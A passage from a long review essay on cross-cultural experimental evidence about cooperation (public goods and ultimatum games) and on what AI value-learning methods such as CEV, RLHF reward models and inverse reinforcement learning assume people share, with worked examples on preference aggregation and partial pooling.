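| Cooperates unconditionally | 3% | 2% | 0% | 10% |

Students in the United States and Britain raised their own contribution by an average of 0.44 tokens for each extra token the others gave, compared with 0.29 in Morocco and Turkey. But most of the variation was between individuals. The others' contributions, the region and the student's background together explained only 14 per cent of the variance in the table entries.

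Students in the United States and Britain made larger ordinary contributions, mainly because they expected more from others. Two people who follow the same rule can give different amounts because their expectations differ. If both give half of what they expect the others to give, one who expects 12 tokens gives 6, and one who expects 4 gives 2. An observer who saw only these contributions might wrongly conclude that the first person was more willing to cooperate.

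There is less evidence from outside universities. Weber and colleagues cite research on groups that manage forests in Ethiopia, which found a share of conditional cooperators similar to that in Western samples. Groups with more conditional cooperators also had healthier forests, so the game seems to measure something that matters in ordinary life.

*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) sorts about 2,600 people in 134 Honduran villages by how they played over several rounds. It classes 48 per cent as conditional cooperators, 8.5 per cent as free riders and 3 per cent as hump-shaped, while 40 per cent fit no type. Free riders made up 26 per cent of the players on the low-cooperation path and none of those on the high-cooperation path. So even if a country has a typical mixture of types, a group within it may lack one of them.

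### Fifteen small-scale societies

The strongest evidence for differences between societies comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. University students typically offer 40 to 45 per cent and reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

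Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, studied 15 societies of foragers, herders and small-scale farmers. Players were anonymous to one another and divided at least a day's wages. Average offers in these societies ranged from about a quarter of the money to 57 per cent, and responses to offers varied just as much.

| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected | Rejected when the offer was 20% or less |
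|---|---|---|---|
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

Nearly half of the offers to Tsimane responders were 30 per cent or less, and the responders accepted them all. So refusing money to punish an unfair offer is not obviously a universal of expression, even at the level of societies. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau sometimes rejected offers of more than half. In their villages, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, and people often refuse large gifts they did not ask for.

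Other results also resembled everyday life. Aché hunters give up their own share of the meat they bring back, and 79 per cent of Aché proposers offered 40 or 50 per cent. The Orma of Kenya recognised the public goods game as a *harambee*, a collection for a local project such as a school, and contributed 58 per cent of their money on average.

Two features of the societies accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in their average offers. One was how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperating with others outside the immediate family. The other combined involvement in markets with the size of settlements and the complexity of political life. Offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either feature. The researchers made these rankings themselves, and they could not tell what caused what.

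Once the researchers allowed for a proposer's group, the proposer's offer had no consistent relationship with their sex, age, schooling or wealth. Group membership accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers, close to the share that country explained in the Global Preferences Survey. Knowing a proposer's society would reduce the error in predicting their offer by about 6 per cent. Most of the variation lay between people in the same society, and the researchers had not measured whatever explained it.

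Some of that variation may have been chance. Each proposer made one offer, so Henrich and colleagues could not separate lasting differences between people from a passing mood or a mistake. They had tested most players' understanding beforehand. Among the Mapuche of Chile, they also ranked players by how well they understood the game, and the rankings did not predict the offers.

People can also make generous offers because they fear that lower ones will be rejected. Three of the societies played the dictator game, which removes this motive because the other player must accept whatever the first one gives. On average, the Orma gave 31 per cent, the Hadza 20 per cent and the Tsimane 32 per cent. Students most often give nothing, but few or none of the players in these societies did so. Concern for the other player's income evidently plays some part, though people gave less than in the ultimatum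 game.

### Whether people keep their type

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, tried to find types without defining them in advance. They had 174 Swiss students choose repeatedly between two ways of dividing money with another person. A statistical model then looked for clusters of people who gave similar weight to the other person's income. Three clusters described the students best:

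- Strong altruists, about 40 per cent, would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when they themselves were ahead, and 19 cents when they were behind.
- Moderate altruists, about half, would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind.
- The "behindness averse", about 10 per cent, would pay 78 cents to take a dollar away from someone who had more than they did, and were otherwise roughly selfish.

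No purely selfish type appeared, although 30 per cent of the Zurich students had been free riders. The price of giving may explain this. In the public goods game, a player gives up 0.6 tokens to provide the others with 1.2, or 50 cents for each dollar they receive. A moderate altruist who will pay at most 15 cents per dollar contributes nothing and looks selfish. Free riding in this game therefore doesn't show that someone lacks all concern for others or is a psychopath.

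The same calculation suggests why strong altruists might cooperate conditionally. Suppose the other three players each give 10 tokens. A strong altruist who gives less than 10 is ahead of the others and willing to pay up to 86 cents for each dollar they gain, so they contribute more. They stop at 10 because giving more would put them behind, and they would then pay only 19 cents. If the estimates carry over to groups of four, 40 per cent of people would match the others exactly and 60 per cent would ride free. Real tables show fewer free riders and far fewer exact matches, so this can be only part of the explanation.

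The model assigned almost every student clearly to one type, and the assignments were stable over time. They also helped predict how the same students would repay trust and reward or punish others in further games. Predictions from the three types used 12 estimated numbers and were almost as accurate as predictions from 640 numbers, four for each of the 160 students. Some predictions were wrong, however. The model predicted that behindness averse students would never repay trust, but they did when it was not too expensive.

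Other evidence on stability is weaker. The Zurich students gave almost the same answers when they filled in a hypothetical table after the experiment, but they did so in the same session. Types in the Honduran villages were fairly stable between earlier and later rounds. In *Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, Albrecht, Kube and Traxler (2018) compared 628 people's willingness to cooperate with their willingness to punish those who did not. The two matched for most people, but a sizeable share of free riders punished other people's selfishness, and some conditional cooperators never punished anyone. How a person behaves in one kind of situation is therefore only a partial guide to how they behave in others.

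The types themselves may also depend on the sample. Bruhin and colleagues mention a survey of 3,500 people in Germany in which about two thirds disliked inequality whether they had more or less than others. No such type appeared among the Swiss students.

### Cooperation or confusion

Some biologists doubt that a rising contribution table is evidence of a wish to reciprocate. In 2016 Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play the public goods game with computers. Many players still gave more when the computers gave more, although no other person could benefit. The researchers concluded that these players had misunderstood the game. A person who wrongly thinks that the most profitable contribution depends on what others give could fill in a rising table out of self-interest.

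In 2024 Wang and colleagues replied with two experiments in which players had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting. They reported that only 2.5 to 4 per cent of players then misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*. They pointed out that in one of the experiments, 74 per cent of players gave the wrong answer, despite having passed the quiz, when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. Players had also again contributed more when the computers contributed more.

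Strømland and colleagues also cite a much larger study, in which about 40 per cent of the 2,042 participants made a mistake about the incentives. The mix of types differed substantially between those who understood the game and those who did not.

A related dispute is about why cooperation declines over repeated rounds. Players usually see both what others gave and what they themselves earned, so they may be reacting to free riders or learning that contributing loses money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 people in Switzerland. They concluded that learning how to increase their own earnings influenced players more than any wish to match fair partners.

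There is some evidence for the usual interpretation. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, contributions did not look random, and only 2.8 per cent of participants said they had not fully understood the task. But people who share a misunderstanding also behave in a regular way, and they would not report a misunderstanding they were unaware of. A better defence is that players may have a habit of reciprocating from daily life, where they meet the same people again, and apply it even to computers. Conditional cooperation would then be a real disposition, though not proof of concern for the other players.

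Participants' confusion probably affects the published shares of conditional cooperators, but nobody knows by how much. It is less of a problem for the results on the Swiss altruists, who only had to choose between two ways of dividing money.

### A universal mixture or one rule

Suppose every society contained about 55 per cent conditional cooperators, 20 per cent free riders and 25 per cent others. That mix would be a universal feature of populations, but not of any single person. We would know the odds that a stranger is a free rider, but not which strangers are. The average would not describe a typical person either, since it would combine people who never contribute with people who match what others contribute.

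Evolution could in principle maintain such a mixture through frequency-dependent selection. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, simulated populations in which more successful strategies left more offspring. Contributions produced a large benefit only when enough players cooperated, as in a hunt that fails with too few hunters. In groups of 12, the population settled at about 56 per cent hump-shaped players and 23 per cent unconditional cooperators. Adding one unconditional cooperator to a group of hump-shaped players was enough to push it over the threshold, so unconditional cooperators did well when rare. Together the two strategies kept out players who never contributed.

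In the simulation, a mixture of types can last, but it differs from the one found in experiments, where only about 10 per cent of people are hump-shaped contributors and unconditional cooperators are very rare. The mixture also changed with group size. In groups of four, 96 per cent of players became conditional cooperators, while in groups of 16 cooperation collapsed. The mixture might therefore differ between societies where people work in small groups and those where they work in large ones.

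Results from small-scale societies more directly challenge the idea that every society has a similar mixture of free riders and cooperators. Henrich and colleagues ran one-off public goods games in which 33 per cent of Michigan students and 38 per cent of Machiguenga gave nothing, compared with only 5 per cent of Tsimane, one of 64 Aché and none of 24 Orma. If 15 per cent of the Aché were free riders who always gave nothing, the chance of finding at most one among 64 people would be less than one in a thousand. The evidence for a recurring mixture is stronger for students in several countries than for all societies.

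The alternative is that everyone follows the same conditional rule with different settings. This is the reaction norm of the evolutionary argument in another form:

contribution = *a* + *bx*

where *x* is what the others give on average, *a* is what a person gives when the others give nothing, and *b* is how strongly the person responds. A free rider has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, an exact matcher has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and someone who always gives everything has *a* = 20 and *b* = 0. *The determinants of trust*, which covers representative samples in six wealthy countries, measures conditional cooperation in this way, as a separate slope for each person. Hump-shaped players need a further setting for the point at which they start to give less.

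But a rule with enough settings fits anyone, including people who ignore what others do. The claim is empty unless its supporters name conditions under which free riders would begin to respond to what others do.

If there are distinct types, people's settings should form clusters with few people in between, whereas a single rule with varying settings could produce a smooth spread. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) describes a quarter of its participants as a distinctive group of "strong" conditional cooperators. In earlier experiments, however, 551 people filled in 397 different tables. The largest group with identical tables was the 86 free riders, but even a smooth spread would leave many people at zero, because nobody can contribute less than nothing. To separate real differences from mistakes, researchers would need thousands of people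 to fill in the table several times.

Researchers could also vary the price of giving for the same people. If free riders are at the low end of a common scale of concern for others, many should start to contribute as giving becomes cheaper, and those with the least concern should start last. If they are a distinct selfish type, they would not contribute at any price.

The most informative evidence might come from people who change groups. Hadza foragers move freely between camps, yet those in the largest camp offered an average of 40 per cent of the stake in the ultimatum game, and those in smaller camps offered 27 per cent. Comparing the same people's offers before and after they move to a large camp would show whether they adjust to their surroundings or whether the camps differ because different kinds of people live in them.

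## What methods for learning human values assume people share

An AI system that is supposed to help people has to find out what they want. In value learning, the system infers this from people's choices, ratings or statements. It rarely has enough evidence about any one person, so its designers assume that people have something in common. Four such assumptions are widespread:

- A shared design: everyone's values grow out of the same psychology.
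- A shared reward: a single scale of better and worse describes everyone's choices.
- Shared errors: people fall short of their own goals in the same ways.
- Shared group values: people from the same country or social group want much the same things.

### Wishes that might converge

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would then act on whatever these wishes have in common.

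Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision and the wish for the right box his volition, and he thinks handing over box A would not help Fred. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

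The AI would do this for everyone and look for agreement. It would consider how strong and settled people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky treats these rules as provisional. The scheme is attractive because programmers would not have to write down a list of moral principles, which would leave out most of what people care about and preserve the mistakes of its time.

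In proposing *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky hopes that people share a core of values but does not assume it. LessWrong's page on the proposal quotes his clarification that the AI "should only act on the coherent parts". He expects some agreement because many disputes come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while goodwill towards everyone adds up. But these effects may not settle disputes over how much weight a shared value deserves.

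Yudkowsky admits he knows little about the people involved. The wish to be a better person "looks culturally universal" to him, but he worries that only 20 per cent of people might be nice or care about niceness. That could be enough to produce all the famous examples of kindness, because history books seldom record the others. The wish might therefore be found in every society even though most people lack it. The majority might then vote to exclude the 20 per cent, and he accepts that his design does not rule this out.

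The scheme could misrepresent anyone whose improved wishes remained in a minority. Yudkowsky writes that the AI would estimate the volition of a population rather than an individual, and that the result might not match anybody's best decision. The scheme also has difficulty with infants and people with Alzheimer's disease or brain damage. He doubts that an AI should extrapolate a six-month-old's wishes from the infant's mind alone, because the infant has no aim of becoming an adult.

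### Copying the drives behind values

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, looks for common ground in the brain rather than in people's considered wishes. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his theory that the brain has two interacting parts. A learning subsystem picks up knowledge and skills during life, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem sets the goals and rewards that guide this learning. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes considers how to make a future AI safe if it learns the way a brain does. One option is to work out which innate drives produce human social and moral feelings, then build an edited version of those drives into the AI.

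Byrnes concentrates on two drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when people we like or admire think well of us, or even when we only imagine that they do. In his later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he would leave out the drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights. He argues that humans at least show that social drives can sometimes produce kindness, while nobody knows whether an AI with directly specified goals is possible. His account of the brain circuits is largely a hypothesis, and some of the nerve cells it requires have yet to be found.

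Byrnes allows that these drives may vary in strength from person to person. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he calls the habit of imagining how one looks to others "almost-species-wide", excluding sociopaths because they feel little or no Approval Reward. He also prefers to explain personality differences by how strong people's innate drives are. This resembles Tooby and Cosmides's view that people share a design whose parts vary in degree.

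But a drive that everyone has can still give people opposite values. According to Byrnes, Approval Reward makes people adopt the norms of those they admire, and those norms may favour honesty in one circle and ruthlessness in another. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. An AI with the same drive would take some of its values from the people it admired, and Byrnes thinks its developers could choose those people. Sympathy also leaves room for choice, since some people care about the feelings of flies and others do not.

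Someone has to decide which human tendencies to copy into an AI. Byrnes is drawn to an AI that, like him, dislikes confusion and takes pride in honesty, and he admits that this may be partly because it is familiar. He also warns that an AI with human drives may not behave like a human, because it will not have a human body or upbringing and the copied drives will probably be incomplete.

### One reward for everyone

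Developers of today's chatbots commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each reply a score, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance of choosing A over B = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

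where *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of the two replies, and exp(*x*) is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Equal rewards give a chance of 50 per cent, and the chance rises towards 100 per cent as A's advantage grows. Turning the formula round gives the gap in reward from the choices:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

Suppose 60 per cent of people firmly prefer A and 40 per cent firmly prefer B. The fitted gap between A and B is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The gap is also 0.41 if everyone leans slightly towards A and chooses it 60 per cent of the time. Researchers can tell these two populations apart by asking everyone twice, but not from one choice per person, however many people take part.

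| Population | Choose A when asked once | Fitted gap | Give the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 60% | 0.41 | 100% |
| Half choose A 90% of the time, half 30% | 60% | 0.41 | 70% |
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 60% | 0.41 | 52% |

A chatbot that always gives reply A suits the last population as well as any chatbot could. In the first population, it gives 40 per cent of people a reply they would never choose, when it could please everyone by finding out which reply each person prefers. Repeated choices still don't show how strong a preference is. Someone who picks A every time may prefer it only slightly, and someone who gives the same answer twice may just be remembering their first answer.

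Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a single reward model learns when people disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing. They proved that when there is hidden context, the fitted rewards rank the options in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any option any score.

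The Borda winner can differ from the option that most people like best. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to discipline a child, and it can give gentle, balanced or strict advice. Sixty per cent of people rank the replies gentle, balanced, strict, and the other 40 per cent rank them balanced, strict, gentle. The balanced reply wins the Borda count, although most people like the gentle one best.

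| Reply | Beats gentle | Beats balanced | Beats strict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Strict | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most people like the gentle reply best, so it wins its comparison with each of the other two, but the balanced reply has the highest average. With the gentle reply's reward set at 0, the Bradley–Terry model gives the balanced reply 0.31 and the strict one −1.24. It therefore predicts that 58 per cent of people would choose the balanced reply over the gentle one, but only 40 per cent do.

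The balanced reply may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But it wins only because the strict reply, which nobody ranks first, is also an option. Without the strict reply, the gentle one would win by 60 to 40. The 60 per cent majority could also make the gentle reply win by falsely claiming to prefer strict to balanced. The averages would then be 60 per cent for gentle, 50 for strict and 40 for balanced. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate replies therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

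Pooling can also fail a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off and lose one point of benefit each when the chatbot mentions the grants, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grants would raise the average benefit by 3.2 points, but four in five users would choose the reply without them, so the reward model would score that reply higher.

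Even when people disagree, pooled learning ranks replies by their average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent between replies and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every reply. Grants break this condition because opinions about them are far more divided than opinions about, say, application deadlines. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from pooled comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because the comparisons do not show how much each person gains or loses.

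They propose that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of one. If a reply wins about half its comparisons against both good and bad rivals, people probably disagree about it. The researchers tried this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some people judged replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Differences between replies explained 89 per cent of the estimated variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77 per cent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined. The method detected the disagreement without data on which instructions each person had received. It cannot distinguish disagreement between people from erratic judgments by individuals.

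### Mistakes that everyone is supposed to make

Using the Bradley–Terry formula also means assuming that people sometimes choose the option they like less by mistake, that these mistakes are random, and that people make them less often the more they prefer the other option. Researchers make a similar assumption, called noisy rationality, in inverse reinforcement learning, where an AI infers people's goals from what they do.

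Real mistakes are often systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. The student underestimated how long the work would take, a common mistake that psychologists call the planning fallacy. An AI should not conclude that the student likes losing sleep and missing deadlines.

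Attributing the wrong mistake to a person can be worse than attributing none. If the AI models the student as caring too much about immediate pleasures, it may infer that writing all night is one of them. Shah and colleagues joke that it might then delete the student's paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

One might hope that an AI could learn people's goals and mistakes together by watching them for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it cannot do so without further assumptions. They treat a person's behaviour, π, as the result of applying a way of planning, *p*, to a set of wants, *R*:

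π = *p*(*R*)

Any set of wants can explain any behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how the person plans. For example, a man who eats cake every evening may want cake and be good at getting it. He may want to avoid cake but plan so badly that he always does the opposite. Or he may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching him for more evenings cannot rule any of them out. His saying that he regrets the cake would not settle the question either, because that is also behaviour that needs an explanation.

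Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, does not work here. Absurd explanations like the three above, in which a person plans perfectly, plans perfectly badly or wants nothing, are simpler than a realistic account of human wants and weaknesses. A realistic account with both the wants and the planning reversed is also about as simple as the original.

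"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that an AI can't work out what people want from their behavior alone. It also needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake or what people are likely to want. The paper argues that people must share such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. If so, developers could build those assumptions into an AI. But people sometimes disagree, and what they agree on may be wrong about unusual people. For example, an AI that assumed everyone wants a sexual partner might mistake an asexual woman's lack of interest for shyness and try to help her overcome it.

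The mistakes may also vary from person to person. Suppose an assistant adds 50 per cent to everyone's estimate of how long a job will take. That suits a user who estimates ten hours for a job that takes fifteen, but it sets aside five hours too many for a user whose ten-hour estimate is accurate.

Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn people's mistakes from data, using simulated people who moved around a small grid to reach rewards. Some were overconfident, some too cautious and some shortsighted. Others gave in to nearby temptations or took long detours to avoid them. The researchers had to assume that each simulated person planned the same way on similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the person was close to rational or that the AI was given the person's goals on some of the tasks. Learning the mistakes worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the AI used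 a neural network to imitate planning, and the network's inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning the mistakes.

A known mistake can even help an AI learn what a person prefers. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with a larger reward on one side of it than on the other. A rational person would keep away wherever the larger reward was, so their behaviour would not reveal which side they preferred. An optimist would take the risk and go for the larger reward, which reveals the preference. The AI can use this evidence only if it knows that it is watching an optimist.

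### Group labels and the people models miss

Developers who doubt that one reward suits everyone can divide people into groups. They might instruct a chatbot to tailor its answers to users in India, or fit a separate reward model for each country. Wikipedia's *Coherent extrapolated volition* mentions a variant of Yudkowsky's proposal that clusters people's volitions to reflect the moral preferences of different cultural groups.

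A country label can help more than the low intraclass correlations (ICCs) for values might suggest. Suppose 66 per cent of people in one country and 34 per cent in another prefer a traditional reply to a modern one. The ICC is only 0.10, but giving each country the reply its majority prefers, instead of giving both the same reply, raises the share of people who get their preferred reply from 50 to 66 per cent. About a third of people in each country still get the reply they don't prefer. If the shares were 99 and 80 per cent, the ICC would again be about 0.10, but the label would make no difference because most people in both countries would prefer the traditional reply.

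The best recent evidence on these questions comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers who worked mainly at Meta. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four replies. For most requests, the researchers had prepared three of the replies, one at each end of a value dimension and one in the middle, and the fourth was the standard answer from Meta's Llama model.

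One analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. In every country most people were near the middle, but substantial numbers fell into each of the four combinations, such as traditional with self-expression. A single setting for a whole country would therefore misdescribe many of its people.

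The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading AI models. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression sides of the two dimensions. In the February 2026 version of the study, the models' range covered only 41 per cent of the human scores. That range left out people who prefer traditional replies or replies that put security first.

The figure of 41 per cent is imprecise because each person answered few requests, only about seven on each dimension if the two had equal numbers. If people picked among the three prepared replies at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the apparent variety among people is noise. The models' scores are steadier because each one is an average of many more replies, but averaging cannot explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

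The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. A user's language can therefore act as an unintended group label. For example, an atheist who writes in Hindi may get a more traditional reply than one who writes in English.

This uniformity also affects what developers can learn from users, because the replies that people compare usually come from the models themselves. When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional reply only 15 per cent of the time and one that put survival values first 30 per cent of the time. A person who wants a traditional reply cannot show that preference by choosing among four secular ones. When the researchers asked a model for four replies at once that represented diverse values, the figures rose to 60 per cent for traditional replies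 and 53 per cent for those that put survival values first.

To test how the variety of replies affects training, the researchers used an AI judge that always chose the reply closer to a given value, such as tradition. Models trained on the usual sets of replies hardly moved towards that value, while those trained on the more varied sets beat their original versions in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Prompting one model for varied replies produced better training data than sampling 21 models in the usual way.

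Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of people's choices, and compared it with two earlier datasets.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People who made them | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

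In the Community Alignment dataset, at least ten people chose among replies to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see where people disagree as well as which reply was most popular. Each person also made many choices, which helps researchers distinguish firm preferences from erratic ones. But the dataset covers only five countries, none of them in Africa or East Asia, and its contributors were paid annotators rather than a random sample of the public.

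### When pooling is the better choice

Ignoring individual differences can be more accurate than trying to measure them. Suppose 99 per cent of people prefer A, and each person has a 5 per cent chance of reporting their preference wrongly. A system that relies on each person's single answer misjudges 5 per cent of people, while one that pools the answers and assumes everyone prefers A misjudges 1 per cent. If only 60 per cent prefer A, pooling misjudges 40 per cent, and relying on individual answers is much more accurate.

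Pooling therefore suits questions on which nearly everyone agrees. In the African study of harm and purity, nearly all participants seemed to judge severe wrongs worse than mild ones, so a system could reasonably assume that a stranger does too. It should be much less confident about whether the stranger considers harm or impurity worse, because participants differed widely on that.

Some decisions also need a common rule because they affect more than one person. If a user asks for help with poisoning a neighbour, the user's preferences cannot settle what the chatbot should do. Developers also cannot just give more weight to whoever feels most strongly. That would help the low-income students who need to hear about grants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

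Yudkowsky argues that an AI should start from a collective decision, even for people who want to be left alone. If it began by granting each person's wishes separately, its programmers would have to decide permanently who counts as a person and how one person's wishes may affect another's. A collective decision could later hand control to individuals, but he thinks a system built on separate wishes could not later switch to collective decisions. When a correspondent objected that a collective start would let a majority coerce people, Yudkowsky replied that building the correspondent's libertarianism into the AI would impose it on everyone else. His main safeguard is a person or procedure that can switch the AI off before its decisions take effect.

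His argument supports making some decisions together, which people can do without having the same values, but it does not justify hiding how divided they are. A town's 60 to 40 vote for a rule shows that two fifths of the voters opposed it, whereas a reward gap of 0.41 could mean either that same split or that everyone was mildly in favour.

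## How much has to be learned about each person

A system that treats every user as average misjudges unusual people, while one that goes only by what each user has told it takes every slip and passing mood at face value. Partial pooling estimates what a person values from both their own answers and everyone else's, giving more weight to whichever is more informative.

### Mixing one person's answers with everyone's

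Suppose people rate from 1 to 5 how blunt they want an adviser to be. The estimate for one of them is

estimate = *w* × own average + (1 − *w*) × population average

*w* = *t*/(*t* + *e*/*n*)

where *t* is the variance between people's true ratings, *e* is the variance of the noise in one answer, and *n* is the number of answers the person has given. Let *t* = 0.5, *e* = 0.4 and the population average be 3. After one answer, the weight on the person's own data is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, so someone who answers 5 gets an estimate of 4.1. If they answer 5 five times, the weight is 0.86 and the estimate is 4.7.

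| Variance between people (*t*) | Weight after 1 answer | After 5 answers | After 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

When *t* is near zero, the system should almost ignore the person's answer, because an unusual answer is more likely to be a mistake than a real difference. At *t* = 0.01, it would take 50 answers to give the person's own data a weight of 0.56, and they would hardly be worth collecting because people typically differ from the average by only 0.1 points.

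A small *t* may only mean that the question is bland. Nearly everyone agrees that generosity is good, but people would disagree far more about how much of their income to give away.

The formula also works badly for rare exceptions, because it assumes that people are spread around an average in a bell curve. Suppose 99 per cent of people want something, 1 per cent do not, and each answer has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If a man says three times that he doesn't want it, and his mistakes are independent, there is a 99 per cent chance that he is an exception. The formula would put a weight of only 0.34 on his answers and predict a 62 per cent chance that he will say yes next time. For traits that a few people simply lack, a system should estimate how likely each person is to have the trait or lack it, instead of moving every estimate towards one average.

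*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied partial pooling to PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. A shared reward model predicted the scores, and Raj compared ways of adjusting its predictions to how 1,394 people used the scale, since some people score everything low and some avoid the extremes. The typical error was 25.5 points with a single adjustment for everyone and 23.7 with a separate adjustment for each person. Partial pooling reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6 per cent lower than with the single adjustment.

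The improvement is limited because correcting for how someone uses a scale almost never changes which of two replies the model predicts they will prefer. The share of correctly predicted choices stayed at 68 per cent. Raj also checked whether demographics could replace the personal data. Of six characteristics, including age, region, education and politics, only gender was clearly related to people's adjustments, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation.

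### Predicting answers a person has not given

A system often has to infer a person's answer to a question from other information about them. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested how well language models do this. They converted 253 questions from the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". The resulting dataset, IndieValueCatalog, records which statements 93,279 respondents chose, about 242 per person.

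The researchers set aside 800 people for testing. For each person, they gave a predictor up to 200 of the person's statements and had it pick the person's answers to 39 other questions. They repeated this with three different sets of 39 questions. In one version, they merged the answers into opposing sides, such as feeling secure or insecure, though a few questions kept more than two options. In the other, they kept the finer distinctions between answers.

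| Method | Two-sided statements | Finer shades |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 55% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, told the person's demographics | 60% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 of the person's answers | 63% | 36% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65% | 49% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 74% | 59% |
| Small language model trained on other people's answers | 75% | 61% |

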